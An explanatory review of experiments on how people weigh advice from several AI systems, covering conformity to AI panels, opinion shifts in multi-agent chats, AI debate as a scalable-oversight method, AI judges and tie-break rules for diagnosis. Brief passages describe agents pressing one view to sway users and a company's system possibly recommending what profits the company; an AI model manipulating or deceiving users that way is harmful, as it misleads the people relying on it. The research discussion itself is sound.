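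When the panel split three to two, participants' decisions did not improve, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion and too much information. Participants did become less confident, but they also switched in only 21 to 30 per cent of conflicts, so the advice had little chance to change their accuracy. They would have done better to follow the majority more often on the reoffending and dating tasks, though they were right to resist it on the income task.

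The right choice would not have been obvious to a participant. If the advisers were independent, a three-to-two majority would be as informative as one adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time. When that majority disagrees with a first answer that is right 64 per cent of the time, the majority has a 57 per cent chance of being right. That is close enough to even that a participant who hesitated was not necessarily confused.

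When the panel was unanimous, participants' final answers matched the panel's in 91 to 97 per cent of cases with three advisers and 94 to 99 per cent with five, so they behaved much like someone who always follows the majority. Their accuracy on these cases therefore can't have differed from the panel's by more than 9 percentage points with three advisers or 6 with five.

### Evidence or social pressure

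On the experiment's reoffending and dating tasks, participants kept their first answer in 33 to 44 per cent of cases where a unanimous AI panel disagreed with it. This is less drastic than the warning Tsuchiya and Baba give in a summary for their university institute, that several AI systems giving the same opinion create an "artificial majority" and that people may "stop thinking and follow them".

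Like Asch's students, people may follow a majority of AI advisers because they take it as evidence (informational conformity) or because they want to fit in (normative conformity). Informational conformity is a mistake only if they overestimate how accurate or independent the advisers are.

Tsuchiya and Baba found little sign of pressure to fit in. They asked participants whether the AI seemed pushy or put pressure on them. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average answer in every group was between 1.1 and 1.6, and it did not differ significantly with the number of advisers. They also tested whether people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves, switched more often. Three of the 18 correlations were significant, one for pressure and two for intelligence, compared with about one expected by chance.

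Some participants described pressure in their written comments. One in the dating task "felt I had to go along" when the panel formed a majority. Another, in the income task, reported changing an answer after thinking in terms of majority voting. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants both conformed and counted votes. One of their arguments is that accuracy would have kept rising with panel size if people had only been counting votes. That isn't certain, because the trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so their errors were probably correlated and the fourth and fifth trees may have added little.

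Tsuchiya and Baba tested whether advisers that seem more human have more influence, as one might expect if social pressure were important. They showed 88 new participants panels of three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. In a separate check, people found these advisers more human, with more emotion and personality. But the new participants did not differ significantly in accuracy, or on any measure of reliance, from those who had seen the plain panels of three.

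The human-like panels did score higher on two of the ten survey questions. Participants in the income task felt more in charge of their decisions, and those in the dating task found the advice more useful for completing tasks with less effort. The first difference may have arisen because the group with three plain advisers reported unusually little autonomy (3.14). The human-like group's score of 3.87 was the same as that of the group with one plain adviser. The researchers also recruited the human-like group later instead of randomly assigning everyone to the two versions, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

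Wrong AI advice can also sway people on easy questions. In four studies reported by Liel and Zalmanson in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, 1,445 crowd workers sorted images, and substantial percentages followed mistaken AI recommendations. Liel and Zalmanson propose that people feel pressure to comply because society and employers treat algorithms as legitimate authorities. Such pressure would not depend on how many advisers agree.

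### Agents that press one view on social issues

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, found stronger signs of social pressure in a different setting. They had 94 people discuss whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people, in a group chat with one, three or five AI agents. The agents all agreed with the participant on one question and disagreed on the other. Participants rated their opinions on a six-point scale before and after the discussions.

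When the agents disagreed with them, participants who talked to three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who talked to one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that having five agents disagree with them made people feel their freedom was under threat, so some resisted changing their views. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

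Participants' opinions became more extreme when five agents agreed with them than when three did (by 0.58 points, compared with 0.13). Neither group differed significantly from people who talked to a single agent, whose opinions became 0.25 points more extreme. It is therefore hard to say that having several agents agree with people, rather than one, made their views more extreme.

Participants also felt more pressure to agree when there were more agents. In their written answers, 3 per cent of people with one agent described pressure, compared with 12 per cent with three and 20 per cent with five. One participant compared the agents to "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". The set-up encouraged this, because a host agent ran the discussion and, according to two participants, pointed out that the others all agreed. Age may also explain part of the difference, because the five-agent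 group was nearly seven years younger on average than the other two, and its younger members reported more pressure on one topic.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, each extra decision tree was another attempt at a question with a right answer, so its vote added evidence. Song and colleagues gave every group the same arguments and changed only how many agents they were divided among. Someone who judged the arguments on their merits should have moved just as far with one agent as with five. The additional shift with three agents is therefore good evidence that the number of agents matters in itself.

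Participants did not report that a larger group of agents influenced them more as a source of information. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as products of the same system, so agreement among them looks like repetition. In this experiment, that view would have been correct. People might still take into account agreement among AI systems that had each worked out an answer, as the participants who predicted incomes did.

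For questions of value, agreement among AI systems also can't show that an answer is accurate, because there is no accurate answer. The systems may agree only because their developers trained or instructed them to favour the same view. The question about video games is partly factual, but Song and colleagues did not score opinions as right or wrong. Their result therefore shows that a group of agents can shift people's opinions, but not whether it makes people's judgement better or worse.

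Song, Tan and colleagues found a similar effect on matters of taste in *The More, the Stronger* (2025). People discussed two paintings with either one or five agents, and five agents moved their opinions significantly more. A company could therefore sway its users by splitting one chatbot's message among several characters, without adding any new reasons.

### Assigning the pattern of opinion at random

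To find out what agreement itself does to people, an experimenter has to control it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, did this with 127 people in the UK and the US, who each discussed a factual claim and a question of value with three GPT-4o agents. One claim was that koalas belong to the bear family (they don't). The researchers assigned each person at random to one of three patterns:

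- all three agents opposed the participant throughout
- one agent opposed the participant and two agreed
- one agent opposed the participant at first, a second joined it in the third round of discussion, and the last in the fourth

After each round, participants rated their opinion from −50 to +50 and their confidence from 0 to 100. On factual claims, opinions changed most when all three agents disagreed with the participant. By the last round, they had moved 0.75 standard deviations further than in the group with one opponent. On questions of value, the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the agents made no difference to how far opinions moved.

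These figures include movement both toward and away from the agents' position. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the three groups did not differ significantly on the factual claims, so some people who faced three opposing agents may have moved further away from them. A companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), classifies how participants' opinions developed. Of the 41 who faced three opposing agents on a factual claim, 10 aligned with the agents, 7 reinforced their first view and 24 went back and forth.

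Random assignment rules out that the unanimous agents had easier questions. But Lee and Lee's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a lone dissenter on a majority's influence. Going from three opponents to one also gives the participant two supporters, so it is not surprising that opinions moved less. A panel equivalent to the split panel in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment would have two agents opposed and one in favour. The agents also took their sides according to the participant's first answer, whether or not it was correct, so their agreement was no evidence of which answer was right. Lee and Lee also measured changes of opinion rather than accuracy.

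The way agreement developed also affected confidence. On factual claims, people who faced three opponents from the start gained confidence sooner than those who faced one. When opposition spread from one agent to all three, confidence rose later but ended 0.77 standard deviations higher than with a single opponent. Lee and Lee suggest that growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. That would be a risk in tools that show AI systems discussing a question, since a system that changes sides may only be copying the others.

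Some participants were more suspicious. They thought repetitive agents were coordinated, or dismissed supportive ones as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. Others distrusted agents that switched sides without explanation. Lee and Lee recommend that interfaces show whether agents share sources and record why an agent changed its position. Users could then judge the agents' independence on a better basis than tone.

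There is less evidence on numerical advice from several AI systems. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated how much weight 69 people gave to recommendations when revising their own forecasts. With a single adviser, they put a weight of 0.65 on a company's AI or 0.55 on a personal AI, leaving 0.35 to 0.45 for their own first forecast. With both AI systems, they kept about a third of the weight on their first forecast. People therefore used both recommendations, whereas many people in the older experiments with human advice fell back on their own view. But these weights don't measure how people respond when two AI forecasts move closer together or further apart. Testing that would require varying the distance between the forecasts at random while keeping their average equally accurate.

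Kitadai and Nakamoto (2026) registered a trial, *The Conformity Effects of AI-Generated Advice on Individual Choice*, that may provide a direct comparison of AI panels with human ones. Participants count objects, such as apples, in four images that AI systems tend to miscount, and then get advice from one or several people or AI systems. The planned sample is 240 people in a laboratory and 200 to 500 online. The trial mainly measures whether people change their answers, not whether they are right to do so. With 60 people in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 23 percentage points or more.

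## Advisers that argue opposite sides

When two AI systems disagree about a scan, each has normally reached its own answer, but a patient can also create a disagreement by telling one system to argue that she has a tumour and another to argue that she doesn't. She then hears the case for both answers even if the systems would otherwise have agreed. Managers have organised disagreement this way for decades, and some AI researchers hope it will let people supervise systems with more expertise than they have.

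### What an assigned opponent can add

Suppose the patient's first system finds no tumour and is right 70 per cent of the time. If an equally accurate second system reads the scan and reports a tumour, her confidence in the first answer should fall to 50 per cent. If she instead instructs the second system to argue for a tumour, her confidence should stay at 70 per cent, because the system would have argued for a tumour whatever the scan showed:

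P(second system argues for a tumour | tumour) = P(second system argues for a tumour | no tumour) = 1

An adviser assigned to disagree will do so whether the first answer is right or wrong, so by Bayes's theorem its disagreement leaves the odds unchanged. Only its arguments can help. It might point out an irregular edge on a scan that the first system missed, which the user could then show to a radiologist. If it can find nothing better than a faint shadow, that is modest evidence that the first answer was right.

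How far she should follow the arguments depends on how well she can judge them. Let c be the probability that the case for the right answer seems stronger to her, and assume that this doesn't depend on whether the first system was right. If the opponent's case seems stronger, the first system's answer is still right with a probability of:

0.7(1 − c) / (0.7(1 − c) + 0.3c)

When c is 0.6, the first answer has a 61 per cent chance of being right, so she should keep it even though she found the opposing case more convincing. She should switch only if c is above 0.7, meaning that she picks out the better case more reliably than the first system reads scans. If the first system were right 90 per cent of the time, c would have to exceed 0.9.

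### One critic or two rival plans

Much of the research on assigned disagreement concerns business planning. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup proposes a plan and another criticises it. In dialectical inquiry, the second subgroup also proposes its own plan based on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Experimenters often compare these methods with consensus, in which the group discusses the problem until everyone accepts a decision.

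Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three methods in 1986. *The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) reports that groups analysed a business case and judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. Groups that used either conflict method made better decisions than consensus groups, but their members were less satisfied with the process.

Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, traced the difference to how well groups used their members' abilities. Groups using either conflict method made significantly better recommendations than their members made individually on average, but consensus groups did not.

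*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers who used the methods repeatedly. Both conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. Managers in the conflict groups re-examined their own assumptions more but were less willing to accept the group's decision. People who saw AI panels split two to one were similarly less comfortable with advice that helped them.

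Chanin and Simko repeated the 1986 design with a computerised business game, but unlike the 1986 participants, their students and managers were more satisfied with the conflict methods. The study had only four groups of students and two groups of managers per method, and it measured how much the groups invested in plant and research rather than how well they decided.

Reviews of the wider literature support the use of assigned critics. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies in the 50 years after Mason's original work on dialectical inquiry. The experiments supported devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

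Part of the benefit may come from having a procedure at all. Fjermestad notes that groups seeking consensus without a set procedure often do worse than groups that follow one. An earlier experiment with online groups, *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005), found dialectical inquiry no more effective than a method called constructive consensus. This result fits the explanation, but experiments with online groups often find no difference between methods.

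Another difference is that managers who hear a good objection can revise a business plan, and the result may be better than anything either side proposed. The patient can only choose between two readings of the scan, one of which is already correct.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with devil's advocates who made the same arguments on instruction. It tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the others didn't know, one who was known to agree with the assigned position, and one who was known to disagree with it. Judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced, the sincere dissenter did better than all three.

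Being assigned the role of devil's advocate seems to have weakened the effect of a person's arguments even when the others knew that the person believed them.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes another experiment, in which each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two other people agreed. In some groups, a third person argued for high compensation, presented either as a real opinion or as a devil's advocate role requested by the experimenter. The experimenters wrote all the messages in advance and kept the arguments the same in both conditions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. In what appears to be the same experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

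When a sincere dissenter and a devil's advocate make identical arguments, only the sincere dissenter shows that someone who considered the case reached the opposite conclusion. That is a reason for doubt even if the argument is unconvincing, so the extra thought that sincere dissent provokes may be partly a sensible response to the dissenter's opinion.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth gives the more psychological explanation that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Pretending may matter less with an AI system, because it can keep answering objections to a position it has no stake in.

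Sincere dissent has limits too. De Dreu and Weingart cite research in which teams decided better when their members preferred different options before the discussion, but add that this benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) reports that four decades of research on real disagreements among managers about strategy had produced no consistent findings.

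### AI debate and consultancy

In AI debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge, who can be a person or another AI system, decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system defends one answer. The experimenter assigns that answer without regard to the truth, so the consultant is right about half the time.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than the judge. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would give the honest debater an advantage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the mixed results that followed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. Debate did better than consultancy in later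 studies where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer directly.

### People as judges of debates

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on Covid-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream scientific views on the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about it were true. GPT-4o played both debaters in 448 sessions and a consultant in another 448, with reference sources to cite. In each session, participants recorded an answer and their confidence, questioned the AI over three rounds, and answered again.

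Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent). The gain from debate was similar for mainstream participants (6.9 percentage points) and sceptical ones (7.0). Mainstream participants' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. The paper's summary presents this gap as the improvement from debate, but about half of it arose because consultancy made these participants less accurate. The corresponding gap for sceptical participants was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

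Mainstream participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15 per cent of sessions under both consultancy and debate. But they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of consultancy sessions and only 8.6 per cent of debate sessions. The second AI adviser in debate therefore helped almost entirely by keeping people from giving up right answers when the other adviser argued against them.

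Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence in an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing from a lone consultant. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always reporting 50 per cent confidence.

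Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 507 people and debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again.

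Participants were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not a significant change. The debate group's gain is probably inflated, because the group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its final score corresponds to 53 right answers out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing.

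Two other groups also read debates, then discussed them. The three groups together had about 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent after they read a debate. This gain is smaller but more dependable. The final figure is clearly better than chance, but still low for anyone with an important decision to make.

Discussing the debate afterwards did not noticeably improve accuracy among people who had already read it. Accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent among those who discussed it with other participants. Among those who discussed it with two AI systems, each assigned to argue one of the statements, accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not a significant change.

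To find out whether people had learned something general, Carro and colleagues asked another group, after the debate, about a different statement on the same topic. This group was right 58.4 per cent of the time, almost the same as people asked about the debated statement, but with about 89 participants this was not significantly better than chance.

Participants' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to their accuracy. They were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 74 per cent of the time when they reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate.

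Both experiments compared debate, which gave people arguments for both answers, with consultancy, which gave them arguments for only one. Neither included a single adviser that argued for both answers. The results therefore show that hearing both sides is better than hearing one, but not that this requires two advisers.

### AI systems as judges

The same debates were less useful to AI judges. Most of the commercial models were right about 85 to 93 per cent of the time before reading anything. Debate significantly improved only GPT-5.2, from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this change was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected of a judge that abandons what it knows and picks between two equally persuasive arguments.

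Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to start with either a true or a false general belief about each topic. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate raised accuracy from 91 to 93 per cent with the true belief and lowered it from 13 to 8 per cent with the false one. Consultancy lowered accuracy with the true belief and raised it with the false one. Some other models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 per cent after debate.

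They then formed panels of three or seven AI judges, with each belief held by at least one judge, and had the judges discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which was not a significant change. In panels of seven judges from a mix of models with different demographic personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = 0.006). Panels of three showed a similar but non-significant difference.

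In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one. In mixed panels, they gave up a wrong answer more often. Both kinds of panel contained opposing beliefs, so assigning different beliefs to copies was not enough to make discussion useful. The mixed panels varied models and personas together, so we can't tell which of these helped. Only the AI panels varied in this way, so the experiment did not test whether a mixed panel of people would do better.

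### AI devil's advocates in groups

A group of people can also assign an AI system to challenge its decisions. This way, no member becomes unpopular for objecting, and social pressure doesn't stop the AI from disagreeing. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues tested a system that challenged groups' conclusions as they predicted risks. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, report that the system led groups to examine information more carefully and could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

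Han and Martelaro tried a similar idea with 45 design students who were redesigning a website for reporting local problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reflected on its work, another followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the site's users, and a third received objections from an AI agent. Both the instructions and the agent led students to reconsider and improve their designs more than reflection alone did. Students with the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those with the instructions. Good written instructions may therefore provide some of the benefit of an opponent, though the task had no right answers to check the designs against.

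Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied people who disagreed with more powerful members of their group. They divided 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" whose pay supposedly depended on the seniors' approval. The groups chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The instructions steered seniors towards a safe option and juniors towards an ambitious one.

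Every group held two discussions, one without AI and one with an AI system that raised counterarguments after every eight messages. In half of the groups, the system also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about the private messages.

Juniors rated the overall experience 3.79 out of 7 without AI, 4.92 when the AI made its own counterarguments and 2.92 when it relayed their messages. Relaying messages also lowered their sense that it was safe to speak, from 4.25 to 3.17. Each AI version had only 12 juniors, but the interviews suggest the relay failed because juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

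The relay made the junior's sincere objection look like one the system had been assigned to make. This protected the junior, but it also hid from the seniors that anyone in the group disagreed. Knowing that a colleague disagreed would have given them a reason to reconsider besides the argument itself. Instead, they saw another objection from a system that objected every eight messages whatever they said.

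Final decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80 per cent of the time. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether the AI improved decisions. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also found that AI counterarguments increased satisfaction, but did not find that they made people feel significantly safer. The juniors' safety scores are identical in both papers, so the earlier paper's 12 groups seem to be among the later paper's 24, and its results are not independent support.

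Another risk is that amplifying minority opinions without checking them could introduce new biases, as the relay system's developers warn in *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A system that always supports the minority will do so even when the minority is wrong.

### An able defender for a false answer

The main objection to assigned debate is similar. When one of two answers is false, a capable system is still assigned to defend it. If both systems would have correctly told the patient that she had no tumour, instructing one to argue otherwise can only give her a reason to reject the right answer.

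Rahman and colleagues' results show how often this happens. Among mainstream participants who started with the right answer, about 13.4 per cent abandoned it after a debate. Among those who started with a wrong one, about 43.4 per cent corrected it. The corrections outnumbered the new mistakes because more than a third of first answers were wrong. If those two rates stayed the same, debate would make people less accurate once their first answers were right more than about 76 per cent of the time:

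0.434 / (0.434 + 0.134) ≈ 0.76

People with good reasons for their first answer might be better at resisting a bad argument, which would raise this limit. But a patient whose usual AI system is right 90 per cent of the time should be wary of replacing its answer with her own judgment of a debate.

Supporters of debate can reply that a lone persuasive adviser is worse. Participants who heard only a consultant changed their answers as follows:

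| Consultant's position | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, and agreed with the participant | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| Wrong, and agreed with the participant | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
| Right, and disagreed with the participant | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| Wrong, and disagreed with the participant | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

Participants who had the right answer abandoned it half the time when a consultant wrongly disagreed. They showed some judgement, since they switched more often when the consultant who disagreed was right. But when the consultant agreed with a participant's wrong answer, fewer than one in five participants found the mistake.

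These figures justify the reply only for an adviser that is wrong as often as the consultant was. Combining the rows, participants finished with the right answer in 84 per cent of sessions when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If they responded in the same way to an adviser that is right with probability p, their accuracy would be:

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This reaches the 70.1 per cent that participants achieved with debate when p is about 0.70. Someone who copied the adviser would also need it to be right about 70 per cent of the time to match debate. Above that level, a single adviser giving its honest answer would probably have helped these participants more than two arguing assigned sides.

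The case for debate is therefore strongest when the adviser's honesty or accuracy is in doubt. A company's system might recommend whatever earns the company money, and a supervisor can't assume that a system more capable than any person is telling the truth. An opponent can then show the judge what the first adviser left out. This works best if the opponent can cite evidence that the judge can check, as the debaters in the Covid-19 experiment could.

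The patient can have her AI systems argue assigned sides without losing the evidence in their own answers if she asks for those answers first. She could show each system the scan separately, note whether they agree, and then ask for the strongest case against the majority's answer. If that case includes something specific, such as a change since an earlier scan, she can ask a radiologist to check it.

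## Leaving the combining to the person or to a rule

A patient who shows her scan to three AI systems and a radiologist has four opinions and needs one decision. She can weigh them herself, or someone can choose a rule in advance that turns them into an answer. Researchers and companies have tried three arrangements:

- The decision-maker sees every opinion, as in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with panels of AI advisers.
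- The decision-maker sees one answer that a rule or another AI system has put together.
- People and AI systems answer separately, and a rule combines their answers.

People are reluctant to average opinions and tend to stick to their own, so a rule might combine opinions better than people do.

### A second person to break ties

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI system judge a case independently. If their answers match, the answer stands. If they differ, a second person, who also works without the AI's help, breaks the tie. On a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of two people and the AI, but the second person only has to judge the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

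Berger and colleagues compared this procedure with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises one person who then decides. They used ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen in colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They simulated the procedure by taking judgements that people had made without AI and working out what every possible pair of people would have decided.

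The tie-break procedure was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, but more than half of the cases came from the rearrest data, where the gain was unusually large. Weighting the ten datasets equally gives an average gain of about 3.4 points. In four datasets the 95 per cent interval for the gain included zero, so the evidence that the procedure is more accurate overall is stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate in any particular task.

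### Why the tie-breaker did better

The two arrangements differ only in how they settle conflicts between the first person and the AI, which arose in about a third of cases. The AI was right in most of these conflicts, but people who received its advice usually kept their own answers. The first two rows of the table show what Berger and colleagues found, and the last column and the other two rows follow from their figures:

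| Who settles the conflict | Right when the AI is right (21% of all cases) | Right when the AI is wrong (13% of all cases) | Right in all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 52% |
| A second person, working independently | 71% | 47% | 62% |
| Nobody: always take the AI's answer | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| Nobody: always keep the first person's answer | 0% | 100% | 38% |

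People who saw the advice were much better than tie-breakers at rejecting the AI's mistakes, mainly because they rejected most advice that contradicted their own answers. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend. Compared with showing people the advice, using a tie-breaker lost about 4.3 points of accuracy on cases where the AI was wrong, but gained about 7.8 points on the more common cases where it was right.

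Berger and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible failings: not being able to tell good advice from bad, and being too reluctant to take advice of any quality. Let H be the share of correct opposing advice that people adopt and F the share of incorrect opposing advice that they adopt. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

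c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A d′ of zero means people adopt good and bad advice equally often, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting advice. The pooled figures of 34 and 20 per cent give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people had some ability to recognise good advice but rejected too much of it.

Some of that apparent stubbornness may come from the method. In four of the datasets, different people worked with and without AI, so the researchers had to infer how often advice changed someone's mind. When everyone working without AI already agreed with the AI's advice, the researchers recorded an adoption rate of zero, although there was no disagreement to resolve. This makes people look less willing to take advice than they were, but it does not affect the accuracy comparison.

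The table also raises an awkward question for the procedure. On these averages, always taking the AI's answer would have settled conflicts just as well as asking a second person. Results varied between datasets, however, and Berger and colleagues' formula shows when the extra person helps. If each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is:

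h² + 2h(1 − h)a

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if a is below h²/(h² + (1 − h)²). Two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time improve on an AI that is right less than about 84 per cent of the time. Above that level, they are wrong more often than right when they overrule it. The real limit is probably lower, because people and AI systems tend to make mistakes on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person was right only 47 per cent of the time.

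### When people are close to guessing

Four of the datasets also included people who received some form of explanation from the AI. The tie-break procedure did better than these people in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. This count overstates the procedure's advantage, because in three of the 11 the people had seen only the explanation, such as highlighted words, and not the AI's answer.

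All three losses came from a task in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Unaided, they were right 51 per cent of the time, while the AI was right 87 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, a tie-breaker who is right only about half the time would lower the procedure's accuracy to about 69 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer along with a statement of its accuracy did 6 points better than the procedure. But the procedure did 6.6 points better than people who received plain advice on the same task, its largest gain in any dataset. Telling people how accurate an adviser is may therefore sometimes improve decisions more than adding a second person does.

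The patient can't read scans, so she would make a poor tie-breaker. The choice of tie-breaker matters even among people with relevant skills. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, poor performers did 17 points better than with AI advice when a high performer broke their ties. But when the tie-breaker was a poor performer, people at every level did 1 to 3.3 points worse than with AI advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that a hospital could have junior doctors read every case and senior doctors handle only the conflicts.

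A second person was needed in 20 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. At those rates, a clinic with 1,000 scans would need 1,200 to 1,490 human readings instead of 1,000. The comparison is also between one person with an AI and up to two people with an AI, so the extra person may account for part of the gain. Berger and colleagues did not test a second person who had also seen the AI's advice.

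*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, suggests that such a test would be worthwhile. Among people without AI help, individuals were right 67.8 per cent of the time and simulated committees 70.5 per cent. The committees would have reached 75.6 per cent if their members' errors had been independent. People who had AI help while diagnosing were more accurate, made more varied errors and gained more from voting. The shared advice seems to have removed many mistakes that people had in common, so keeping people away from AI isn't always the best way to keep their errors diverse.

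### Physicians and language models

The tie-break rule suits questions with two answers, but a doctor who is working out what is wrong with a patient may have hundreds of possibilities to consider. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses, which physicians had made for 2,133 written cases, with lists from five language models: Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B. Software first matched different names for the same disease. A diagnosis then earned points from each list, equal to the source's weight divided by the rank it gave the diagnosis:

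score = sum of (weight / rank)

Suppose a physician and two models have equal weights. The physician ranks a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. One model ranks pneumonia first and a clot second, and the other ranks heart failure first and a clot second. The clot scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, pneumonia scores 1.5 and heart failure scores 1, so the clot comes first overall although neither model ranked it first. In the study, the weights depended on how accurate each model and the physicians as a group had been on a separate fifth of the cases.

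Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85 per cent of physicians. Adding a single physician's list of diagnoses still improved the results of every model and of all five combined. The models missed the right diagnosis in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had listed it in 30 to 38 per cent of those. Physicians missed it in 49 per cent of cases, and the models listed it in 31 to 51 per cent of those.

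Physicians and models do not err independently. The best model and a physician both missed the right diagnosis in about 24 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent if their errors had been independent. This is an error correlation of about 0.3, not far below the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine AI judges. But on an open question, two wrong answers do much less harm if they name different diseases. Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong. Physicians' mistakes were therefore less likely than other models' mistakes to add to the score of a model's wrong answer, while correct diagnoses from physicians and models accumulated.

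Groups of physicians needed the models less. Five physicians together missed the right diagnosis in only 22 per cent of cases, and a model supplied it in 17 to 32 per cent of those cases. Still, adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

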